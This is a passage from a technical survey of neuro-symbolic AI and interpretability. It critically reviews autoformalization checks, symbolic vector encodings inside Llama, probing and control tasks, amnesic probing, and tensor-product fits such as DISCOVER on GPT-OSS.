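Defenders of these systems can reply that a written formula at least gives people something to check. Someone reading the formulas about Harry can see that Person(Harry) is missing and add it. The solver also takes over the long derivations, which are tedious to check. *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that extracted family relations for a program and stayed accurate as questions required more steps, while the same model using chain-of-thought fell behind. With such a program, a person only has to check the extracted facts and the program's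 rules.

Added axioms are easy to find because a program can compare the axioms before and after the proof, which is how Kim and colleagues found GPT-5's 107 cases. Substituted meanings are harder to find. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judging model didn't flag the error. When the researchers checked 50 of the judging model's decisions by hand, they found six errors it had missed. It had also wrongly flagged formulas that were logically equivalent to the correct ones.

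A second translation can replace the judge. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a formula back into ordinary language, turn that text into a new formula, and use a formal tool to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the method tries to find and repair the step that went wrong. They tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on Texas transport and wildlife laws. Rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed, so the check does separate better translations from worse ones. But rules that pass can also have errors. The wrong formula about Max would become "a design that Max adores", which would then produce the same wrong formula and pass the check.

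Catching that error requires comparing the back-translation with the original text. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) automates this by using fixed rules to turn the formula back into a sentence, then scoring how similar that sentence is to the original. In one example, the formula omits the building that is the object of an action, so the new sentence omits it too. Fixed rules work better here than a language model, which might guess the missing word and hide the omission. The similarity score is cruder, because swapping who did what to whom can reverse a sentence's meaning while keeping all its words.

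People can check formulas directly if each one is small. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a system that proves properties of computer programs one step at a time, with a language model translating each step into logic. The researchers checked every translated step by hand. The model translated pure mathematics well but sometimes omitted a condition from earlier in the proof, such as a limit on a variable. Such an omission can make the solver reject a correct step, so a rejection may be due to an error in the translation rather than in the proof.

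Contracts are harder to check because they often leave assumptions unstated. One clause in Wang and colleagues' data lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The claim to be checked is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. This follows if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. A lawyer might assume it does, but the clause doesn't include that assumption. When the researchers relabelled the data by strict logic, 89 examples changed from entailed or contradicted to neutral, and only 18 changed the other way.

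Adding the assumption to the formulas would make the claim provable, but someone has to decide whether the contract justifies it. Two annotators applying the strict definitions agreed on 81% of examples. Most of their disagreements were over whether a clause entailed a claim on its own or needed a further assumption. For those clauses, even a careful reader can't settle whether the formula is faithful by comparing it with the text, because people disagree about what the text implies.

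## Converting a language model's hidden states into symbolic vectors and back

The solvers in Logic-LM and LINC receive formulas that a language model has written as text. Other systems read symbols directly from the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word) and passes to the next layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. A tool has to learn to translate these numbers into symbols.

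### Symbols as long vectors

In a vector symbolic architecture, every symbol is a long vector, usually a random one, and a few fixed operations combine these vectors into larger structures. The simplest version uses only the entries +1 and −1. Binding joins a symbol to its position by multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Adding the results then combines several of these pairs in one vector of the same length. Here is the number 42 in vectors with eight entries:

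| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| tens | +1 −1 +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 |
| 4 | +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 +1 −1 |
| tens × 4 | +1 −1 −1 +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 |
| ones | −1 −1 +1 −1 +1 +1 +1 −1 |
| 2 | +1 −1 −1 −1 +1 −1 +1 +1 |
| ones × 2 | −1 +1 −1 +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 |
| 42 (the two products added) | 0 0 −2 +2 +2 −2 0 0 |
| 42 × tens | 0 0 −2 +2 −2 −2 0 0 |

Without binding, 42 and 24 would have the same vector, because 4 + 2 equals 2 + 4.

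The last row shows unbinding, which recovers the digit in the tens position. Multiplying by "tens" a second time cancels it, because each of its entries times itself is 1. This leaves the vector for 4 plus noise from the other pair. To identify the digit, a program multiplies the result entry by entry with each digit's vector and adds up the products. The sum is 8 for the digit 4 and 0 for the digit 2, so 4 is the better match.

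Unrelated vectors with only eight entries often look similar by chance. With 4,096 entries, the similarity of two random vectors is typically about 0.016, on a scale where identical vectors score 1. A long vector can therefore hold several pairs before noise from these chance similarities makes them hard to recover. Tensor product representations, a related scheme, can avoid this noise but need longer vectors.

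### Arithmetic in the middle of a language model

Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, used symbolic vectors to let a language model hand over arithmetic to ordinary code. Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, describes the system in detail. Its binding operation is circular convolution, written ⊛, which mixes all the entries of two vectors without making the result longer. The question "What is 842 mod 910?", which asks for the remainder after dividing 842 by 910, becomes

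n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2) + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0) + type ⊛ modulo

where n₁ and n₂ mark the first and second number. The system answers such a question in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B processes the question as usual until layer 17 of 32. There, an encoder consisting of one trained layer converts the last token's hidden state into a symbolic vector with 2,048 entries.
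2. A program unbinds the problem type and the digits, then runs the Python function for that type of problem.
3. The program writes the result as a new symbolic vector, which a decoder converts into a hidden state.
4. The system averages this hidden state with the original one, and Llama's remaining layers produce the answer.

The encoder learns from the correct symbolic vector for each question, so it has a label for every symbol. At layer 17, it misreads 0.57% of hundreds digits, 1.2% of tens digits and 0.49% of ones digits. It always correctly identifies problem types that were in its training data.

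The program intervenes only if the problem type in the vector has a similarity above 0.8 to a known type. For the question "What is 920 mod 895?", the similarity to "modulo" was 1.03. For a question about integer division, which was not in the training data, the closest match was again "modulo", at 0.57, so Llama answered without the program.

The decoder needed two rounds of training. In the first, it learned to turn the symbolic vector for a question back into Llama's hidden state for that question. In use, however, it receives the vector for a solution. Llama's later layers normally receive a hidden state that describes the problem, and one that describes the answer can disrupt their calculation. Dhanraj and Eliasmith therefore trained the decoder further, this time to raise the probability the whole model gave to the correct answer.

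After the first round of training, the decoder's output is a translation that a researcher can compare with Llama's real hidden states. The second round trains the decoder to produce any vector that leads the later layers to the right answer, even if it doesn't resemble how Llama represents that number on its own.

### What the decoded digits explain

Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained the system on eight types of problem with numbers of up to three digits. They compared it with Llama alone, with Llama reasoning step by step, and with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. Dhanraj reports these percentages of correct answers:

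| Problem | With the algorithm | Llama alone | Step by step | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 98.7 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 |
| Multiplication | 95.6 | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.2 | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 |
| Least common multiple | 87.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Square, then modulo | 58.9 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 |
| Bitwise "and" | 91.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Bitwise exclusive-or | 99.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
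| Bitwise "or" | 97.6 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Addition (not in training) | 98.2 | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 |
| Integer division (not in training) | 97.4 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 |

According to the published summary, the system solves 15.4 times more problems than step-by-step reasoning and LoRA. That figure is an average of the ratios for each problem type, so types where a baseline scores close to zero inflate it. For exclusive-or, the ratio to step-by-step reasoning is 90. Average accuracy over the eight trained types is 90.4% for the system, 30.8% for step-by-step reasoning and 20.7% for LoRA. This comparison is still uneven, because Python does the arithmetic for the system and Llama does it for the other two methods. A language model that can call a calculator would be a fairer baseline.

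For multiplication, the decoded symbols explain the answers well. Llama alone almost never multiplies correctly, so nearly all the right answers must come from the algorithm, and a person can read which numbers it multiplied. The explanation is less certain for the greatest common divisor, which Llama alone gets right 62.6% of the time. Half of the original hidden state still reaches the later layers, so Llama's own calculation can affect the answer without appearing in the symbols.

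The model's answer can also differ from the program's result. In a later experiment, a stronger encoder read more than 99% of the digits in modulo problems correctly, but the system answered only 87.0% of the problems correctly. Each problem has six digits, so misread digits can account for fewer than half of the errors. Dhanraj suggests that changing one hidden state at one layer may not be enough to redirect Llama's own calculation. In such cases, the symbols show a correct calculation that the model did not follow.

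The symbols don't explain how Llama would have solved the problem by itself, because the algorithm does that part of the work instead. For example, Llama adds perfectly without help, but the system has no algorithm for addition and doesn't show how Llama adds.

Dhanraj concludes from the linear encoder's success that Llama keeps the two numbers and the problem type separable, since a linear encoder can only rearrange information already in the hidden state. This is good evidence that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that Llama calculates with it in this form. Dhanraj also takes the similarity of 0.57 between integer division and modulo as a sign that Llama computes them in related ways, but the encoder may simply represent the two questions similarly.

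The stronger encoder is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of all the tokens in the question. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 93.1% with this encoder and 53.6% with the linear one when training data were scarce and the questions varied in wording. But it reads digits best at layers 1 and 2, where Llama has barely begun to process the question. Each three-digit number is a single token, so the encoder may just learn which digits each token stands for. This encoder is a better way to pass numbers to a program, but it reveals even less about Llama's reasoning.

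### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a model that learns to predict some property from another model's hidden states. The encoder in Dhanraj and Eliasmith's system is one example. The difficulty with probes is that a powerful enough one can derive the property on its own from other information in the hidden state. If a probe correctly labels "walk" as a verb, the language model may have determined the word's role in the sentence, or the probe may have identified the word and learned that "walk" is usually a verb.

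Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict these labels. The language model can't have learned them, so the probe has to memorize them. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity. These are their results for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model:

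| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so we can infer little from its 97.3% accuracy about the grammar ELMo encodes.

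Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize.

Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but they have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward pure memorization and don't resemble natural language, because each word keeps the same random label everywhere, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels and so seemed unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the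 assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

### Removing what a probe finds

A researcher can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds by removing that information and seeing whether the model's output gets worse.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions in the hidden state that the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

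A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy and the end with 83.1%. But removing the information about phrase starts from BERT's last layer slightly raised its word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%, and removing the information about phrase ends raised it to 94.3%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had no clear relationship to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

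These predictions were easy because BERT could see the word it had to name. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, so BERT did use this information slightly. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may have already used the information. Deleting it from one layer only tests whether the model needs it after that point.

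Removing part-of-speech information seemed to have a much larger effect, but Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that the original method deletes too much. They repeated the experiment and tried two more precise methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy in naming visible words, which was 94.1% before any removal:

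| Method of removing detailed parts of speech | Directions | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, Elazar and colleagues | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Repeated probes, second experiment | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean Projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In the second experiment, random deletion did more damage than deleting the parts of speech, so the loss of accuracy doesn't show whether BERT uses them. The more precise methods show that BERT does use them, but the effect is far smaller than the original result suggested. The finding about phrases is less vulnerable to this criticism because it involved only 36 and 22 directions, and removing them did no harm.

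### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, use vectors of +1 and −1 to read concepts from language models. In their main test, a language model has to complete an analogy such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The probe takes the last token's hidden states from the middle layer to the final one and compresses them into one vector. A network with 55 to 71 million parameters then converts this into a symbolic vector, which should equal

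Denmark × krone + Mexico × peso

after rounding each entry to +1 or −1. Multiplying by "Mexico" should then give "peso" plus noise. Bronzini and colleagues compare the result with the vectors of the concepts in the analogy, out of a list of 2,996, and count a concept as present if its similarity exceeds 0.1.

The probe recovered the right answer in 83% of cases, averaged over six language models. It did much worse on arithmetic analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to". In the two models examined in detail, it found no concepts in about 90% of these analogies.

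The language models themselves were much less accurate. OLMo-2, the best of them, predicted the right next word 48% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout only 8%, partly because it often predicted a space. For nearly half of the analogies, the right word was not among Llama 4 Scout's five most likely continuations. In 70% of these cases, the probe found both the right answer and the word it was paired with. Bronzini and colleagues conclude that the model's internal state often contains an answer that the model does not output.

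But the probe may have supplied the answer itself. In training, its target always included the correct answer, whether or not the language model would have given it. The test analogies reused the word pairs from training and changed only the phrasing, from "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso" to a full phrase. If the hidden state contains just "Mexico" and the idea of currency, a large probe can fill in "peso" from its own training.

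The two control tests don't rule this out. In one, Bronzini and colleagues shuffled the hidden states, and the average similarity between the predicted and correct symbolic vectors fell from as much as 0.89 to about 0.5. In the other, they tried unbinding with concepts unrelated to the input. These tests check whether the probe needs the right hidden state, but it would also need that to look up "peso" for Mexico. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would pair each country with a random currency and check whether a newly trained probe could learn those pairs too. Testing on pairs that never appeared in training would also help.

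The main experiments also do not test whether the language model uses the concepts. The probe converts hidden states into symbols but cannot convert symbols back, and Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents causal validation. They built a separate two-way version to steer a model's output. Successful steering would show that a model responds to an inserted concept, but not that the concepts found by the one-way probe produced its original answers.

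In a second study, they applied the probe to 10,000 questions about short texts. One question was what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from. The right answer was "solar energy and water", but Llama 3.1 answered "water and heat". The probe found "hydrogen" among the concepts in Llama's hidden states before the answer began, but not by the end. Over all the questions, the concepts' similarity to the question fell by 4.8% while Llama was answering, and by 8.0% when the answer was wrong.

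Bronzini and colleagues suggest that Llama's errors may come from losing focus on the question. The evidence is weak, since the correlation between answer quality and the share of question-related concepts at the end was only 0.2. The wrong words in an answer could also have changed the hidden states, rather than the hidden states causing the wrong words. A direct test would be to put "hydrogen" back into the hidden state while Llama is answering and see whether the answer improves.

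## Replacing a network's vectors with explicit symbolic structures

The Hyperdimensional Probe reads concepts out of a language model's vectors. In a stricter test, researchers build a vector from named symbols, substitute it for the network's own vector, and run the rest of the network. If the output is still correct, the symbols capture what the rest of the network needed from the original vector.

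Replacing a network's vectors with explicit symbolic structures requires a rule for turning such a structure into a vector. One such rule is Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, which he described in detail in 1990.

### Fillers in roles

A tensor product representation treats a structure as a set of elements, called fillers, each occupying a position, called a role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product, written ⊗, binds a filler to its role by multiplying each entry of one vector by each entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers. The sum of the tables for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

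McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a version with one more step, which turns the table into a vector of whatever length a network uses:

*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ is the vector of a filler and *r*ᵢ the vector of its role. The matrix *W* can stretch, rotate and resize the result, and *b* shifts it by a fixed amount.

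For a two-letter example, leave out *W* and *b* and let each letter be a single number, with A = 1 and C = 3. The role "first" has the vector (1, 1) and the role "second" has the vector (1, 2). Then

CA = 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 2) = (4, 5)

AC = 1 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, 2) = (4, 7)

As with 42 and 24, the two orders have different vectors. Nobody would recognize C and A in (4, 5), but unbinding recovers them. Multiplying (4, 5) entry by entry with (2, −1) and adding the products gives 8 − 5 = 3, so the first letter is C. Doing the same with (−1, 1) gives −4 + 5 = 1, so the second letter is A. Each unbinding vector gives 1 when multiplied this way with its own role vector and 0 with the other. Such vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than entries in each role vector, recovery is only approximate.

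### A network built on roles

Some designers build these structures into the network. *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes one such network, TP-N2F, which turns problems stated in words into short programs. In one problem, subtracting 20 from 60 percent of a number gives 88, and the task is to find the number. The correct program adds 20 and 88, divides 60 by 100, and divides the first result by the second, which gives 180.

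TP-N2F reads the problem one word at a time. For each word, one part of the encoder chooses a filler from a learned list and another part chooses a role. The encoder binds the two and adds the results for all the words. A further network converts this sum into a starting point for the decoder, which writes the program one operation at a time. The decoder treats its hidden state as a structure of the form

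*a*₁ ⊗ *r* ⊗ *p*₁ + *a*₂ ⊗ *r* ⊗ *p*₂

where *r* stands for the operation, *a*₁ and *a*₂ for its two arguments, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the first and second argument positions. Unbinding a position and then the operation leaves the vector for one argument.

On MathQA, a set of about 37,000 word problems, TP-N2F generated the exact reference program for 71.9% of the test problems. The best comparable network without such structures reached 67.0%. Replacing either TP-N2F's encoder or its decoder with an ordinary one lowered this accuracy by between three and four points. Final-answer accuracy improved less, from 54.0% to 56.0%, but about 30% of the dataset's reference programs don't produce the listed answer.

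Chen and colleagues also say that the structures make the model more interpretable. In selected questions, they found that phrases with similar meanings tend to share a filler. For example, "increment" and "add" both receive filler 105, and "positive integer" and "positive number" both receive filler 27. Roles seem to mark a word's function in the problem. Words with role 12 indicate what to compute, and words with role 3 give the information needed to compute it. The vectors for operations also form sensible groups, such as one for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

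The decoder uses its unbound vectors to choose each operation and argument. The meanings of the encoder's roles are less certain. Training produces numbered roles, and people infer what each one means from the words that receive it, as they did with the numbered relations in GLIDR. The encoder also gives each word a weighted mixture of fillers and roles, so "role 12" is only the largest part of the mixture. Changing a word's role from 12 to 3 and checking whether the program changes to match would test a role's meaning better than a list of examples.

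Chen and colleagues also prove that when the decoder outputs the right operation, its hidden state must equal a structure of the intended form plus a remainder that doesn't affect unbinding. This follows from how the decoder reads its state and would be true of any state that led to the right program, so it doesn't show that the encoder's roles mean what people think they mean.

### Fitting the structure to an ordinary network

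Ordinary networks may also learn such structures without being designed to. Fernandez, Çelikyılmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Analyzing Vector Encoding of Symbolic Representations*, trained a standard recurrent network on a small formal language. Each expression lists some symbols with their roles and specifies one role, and the network must output the symbol that fills it. If the network represents an expression as a sum of vectors for its symbol–role pairs, then exchanging one pair for another should change the vector by the same amount, whatever else the expression contains. This was approximately true. But the vector for an expression with two pairs was not the sum of the vectors for the two pairs alone, so the pattern held only among expressions with the same number of pairs.

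McCoy and others introduced a more complete test, DISCOVER, in 2019 and applied it to recurrent networks. In 2020, Soulos and others developed a version that learns the roles by itself, and used the fitted structures to edit a network's vectors. The 2026 paper extends the method to large language models. It has three steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every element of an input.
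2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vector for each training input.
3. For new inputs, give the formula's vector to the rest of the network and count how often the complete output is right.

McCoy and colleagues call the result of the last step approximation accuracy. They first applied the method to ten recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. All ten networks do this perfectly. An encoder compresses the list into one vector, and a decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. The researchers tried five role schemes:

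| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from last | 6 |
| Two-sided | second from the left and third from the right | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | present | 1 |

With two-sided roles, the decoder wrote the correct list at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, which makes sense because the network has to write the last letter first. Left-to-right roles did poorly, as did bag-of-words roles, which record the letters without their order.

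The failures make the success more informative, because they show that the formula can't imitate just any vectors. With left-to-right roles, for example, it must satisfy

*v*(Q M Z) − *v*(Q S) + *v*(V S) = *v*(V M Z)

where *v* is the vector for a list. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would break this equation.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network architectures and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. Two-sided roles gave an average accuracy above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the twelfth. The neighbour scheme always did worse, although its 729 roles give the formula far more numbers to adjust. The bag-of-words scheme worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, so the method doesn't find order in every network.

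### Sentences stored in a full stop

No single vector in a language model has to contain a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop, the first point at which the model has processed all of it. They studied five layers in each of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b. For each layer, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding list or sentence from the full stop's vector, then gave that network the fitted vectors instead.

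Reconstructions from the fitted vectors were perfect for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". The fitted vectors worked about as well as the real ones for lists of three to five nouns, and better than the real ones for more complex sentences. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, reconstruction was 71% accurate with the model's own vectors and 96% accurate with the fitted ones. McCoy and colleagues think that the model's vectors follow the role structure imprecisely and that the formula removes the noise.

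If so, the formula describes an idealized version of the model. That may be helpful, but a faithful explanation would also reproduce the model's mistakes. Like other probing experiments, this one doesn't show that the language model uses the structure.

The best roles were two-sided word positions, which worked better than the grammatical roles a linguist might expect, even when the reconstructing network had to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The full stop's vector seems to store mainly word order.

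### Four domains in GPT-OSS

To find out whether a language model uses the structure, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS and let the model produce the answer. The model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, pick the logical conclusion that follows from two premises, and work out what a short Python function returns. In three separate language tasks, it had to put sentences into the passive, change their tense, or turn them into questions.

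The researchers replaced all the vectors for the part of the prompt that varied between problems, at all 25 layers. The most successful scheme used roles specific to each task. In this scheme, each word's vector contains that word and all the earlier ones, and an earlier word's role records its own position and the current word's. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" contains "spy" in the role of "subject noun, seen from the verb".

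With these roles, GPT-OSS was nearly as accurate as with its own vectors. The largest loss was about 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. Accuracy was lower with simpler schemes, in which each vector contains only its own word or the earlier words have no order.

These figures measure how often the answers are correct rather than how often they match the original network's answers. The difference hardly matters for the list-reversing networks, which are always right. But GPT-OSS solves only 76% of the logic problems by itself, so with the fitted vectors it could get a similar score while failing on different problems. Similar accuracy is therefore only indirect evidence of behavioural faithfulness.

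### Moving "clever"

Because the formula adds a separate vector for each pair, it also implies a way to change one part of a structure. To turn the list Q M Z into Q M U, a researcher subtracts the fitted vector for "Z in third place" from the network's own vector and adds the one for "U in third place". The network should then behave as if it had read U. This intervention worked almost perfectly in the letter networks.

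The same method can move a word. Suppose GPT-OSS reads "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The researcher subtracts "clever" as an adjective of the subject and adds it as an adjective of the object. The model should then respond as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of intervention on GPT-OSS, with an average success rate of 90.3%. These are some of the results:

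| Intervention | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Changing a number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Swapping two numbers in an expression | 97.8% |
| Changing which function a program calls | 95% |
| Moving a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Moving an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Moving a phrase such as "near the actor" | 89.2% |
| Moving a clause such as "who helped the doctor" | 95.8% |

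Since later vectors also encode earlier words, a complete intervention changes many vectors. When the researchers changed only the edited word's own vectors, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but moving it worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in the word's own vectors and spreads information about its position over later ones.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether these edits depend on grammar or only change a word's place in the sequence. They used pairs of edits that both move an adjective from fifth to eighth place. In one sentence, the edit moves "popular" out of a phrase attached to the subject and into the object, while in the other it moves "popular" out of the object and into a phrase attached to the object. If only word order mattered, either edit would work in either sentence.

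For phrases like these, the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong edit at most 7%. For clauses beginning with "who", the matching edit always did better, but the wrong edit worked in up to 61% of cases. The vectors therefore reflect grammar, but some edits evidently also work through word order.

### Combinations that the fit has never seen

A good fit doesn't prove that a network combines roles and fillers. The network might have an unrelated vector for every pair, so that its vectors for "C in third place" and "C in first place" had nothing in common. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, *W* can store a separate vector for each pair, so the formula will fit this network as well.

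McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with two artificial encoders whose structure they knew. One built its vectors from fillers and roles, and the other gave each filler-role pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both well on familiar pairs. On pairs left out of the fitting, it succeeded with the first encoder and failed completely with the second. Unseen pairs are therefore a much better test than the main reported accuracies, even the 99.98% for list reversal.

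They therefore left out some pairs, such as C in third place, when fitting the real networks. A formula with no information about *n* of the pairs could still place all the other letters and order the remaining *n* correctly by chance once in *n*! tries, which is half the time for two unseen pairs and one time in six for three. The fitted formulas clearly beat this baseline in all the letter networks except the ordinary transformer that alternates letters. They also beat it for the full stops in all seven language models, except in some first layers.

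The results often depended on a penalty that discourages the formula from using more vector entries than it needs. In tests on three of the language models with five unseen pairs, accuracy was zero without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. For GPT-OSS, these are the accuracies with two unseen pairs, on the examples that the researchers used to choose the strength of the penalty:

| Task | Without the penalty | With the best penalty |
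|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Logic | 79% | 94% |
| Code | 93% | 100% |
| Passive sentences | 100% | 100% |
| Change of tense | 100% | 100% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% |

Arithmetic is the exception, with a result of 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and no clear improvement over the baseline in the final tests. Edits to numbers succeed 97.8% of the time when the data used to fit the formula included those numbers in the same positions, but there is little evidence that GPT-OSS represents "3 as the first number" by combining reusable parts.

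### What the formula leaves out

In this version of DISCOVER, the experimenter supplies the role scheme. McCoy and colleagues wrote the roles for the GPT-OSS tasks using their own knowledge of arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Experimenters can use the method to reject a bad scheme, but not to find a good one. Soulos's version learns the roles, so experimenters wouldn't have to supply them, but they would have to work out what the learned roles mean.

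A richer scheme can also fit a network that uses a simpler one. Two-sided roles, for example, contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they would perfectly fit a network that uses only left-to-right positions. A successful fit shows that the scheme includes what the rest of the network needs, but the scheme may also include distinctions that the network doesn't make. McCoy and colleagues say that ruling this out would require simplifying the scheme until any further cut reduced accuracy, which they didn't do. The method also can't identify the exact form of binding, because its formula can reproduce all the major vector symbolic architectures.

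The method describes a network's vectors but doesn't explain how the network produces them, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks calculate tensor products. They also leave open how later parts of a network use the vectors. The formula for 7 + −6 × 3 adds a contribution for each number and sign according to its position. It has no term for the product, −18, so it describes how GPT-OSS represents the question but not how the model multiplies.

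McCoy and colleagues describe the formula as interpretable. This is fair for its list of fillers and roles, because people can read which pairs go into the formula and predict what exchanging one should do. But they can't read *W*. For the code task, which has 3,771 roles, *W* uses 14.4 million weights at each layer of GPT-OSS to convert a table of 5,000 numbers into a vector of 2,880.

Even a correct account of a network's vectors may not predict what the network does with new combinations. Networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appears only as a subject often make mistakes when it appears as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may create orderly vectors only for the combinations in the training data.

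### Whether the parts cause anything

In 1990, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that a network doesn't actually contain the parts of Smolensky's vectors. When someone writes "the clever doctor", the word "clever" is on the page, and a reader or a machine can respond to it. A network that stores CA as (4, 5) doesn't store 3 × (1, 1) separately. The vector (4, 5) is also the sum of (1, 0) and (3, 5), and of infinitely many other pairs. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that only the activity of the network's units affects what happens next. A part that a mathematician can recover from the total therefore need not cause anything, and it can't explain why the network treats related sentences in related ways.

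DISCOVER's interventions partly address this. Of the many ways to split up a vector, the one based on fillers and roles predicts what happens when researchers replace one part with another. Moving "clever" changes GPT-OSS's answer in the expected way, so the answer depends on that component of the vector. This dependence is most of what matters to someone who wants to predict or correct the model's behavior.

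Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that each edit only replaces one whole vector with another. The new vector resembles the one the other sentence would have produced, so the model gives the other sentence's answer. To show that a part has its own effect, researchers would have to find the step at which later layers pick it out, and DISCOVER doesn't look for such a step. TP-N2F is designed to have one. Its decoder computes a separate vector for each argument and chooses the argument from that vector, so at that point the part exists by itself and causes the output.

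The objection belongs to a larger dispute about whether networks can do without symbols. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a network could behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues take a middle position, that networks closely approximate symbol systems but don't fully match them. They point to the 90.3% average for interventions, which is too high for the symbols to be irrelevant but too low for GPT-OSS to be processing them exactly as a symbol system would.

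### Whether any algorithm would fit

Another objection concerns causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables and a map that assigns part of the network's hidden state to each variable. The researcher then runs the network on one input, but replaces the part assigned to one variable with the same part from a run on another input. The output should change exactly as it would if the same replacement were made in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it does.

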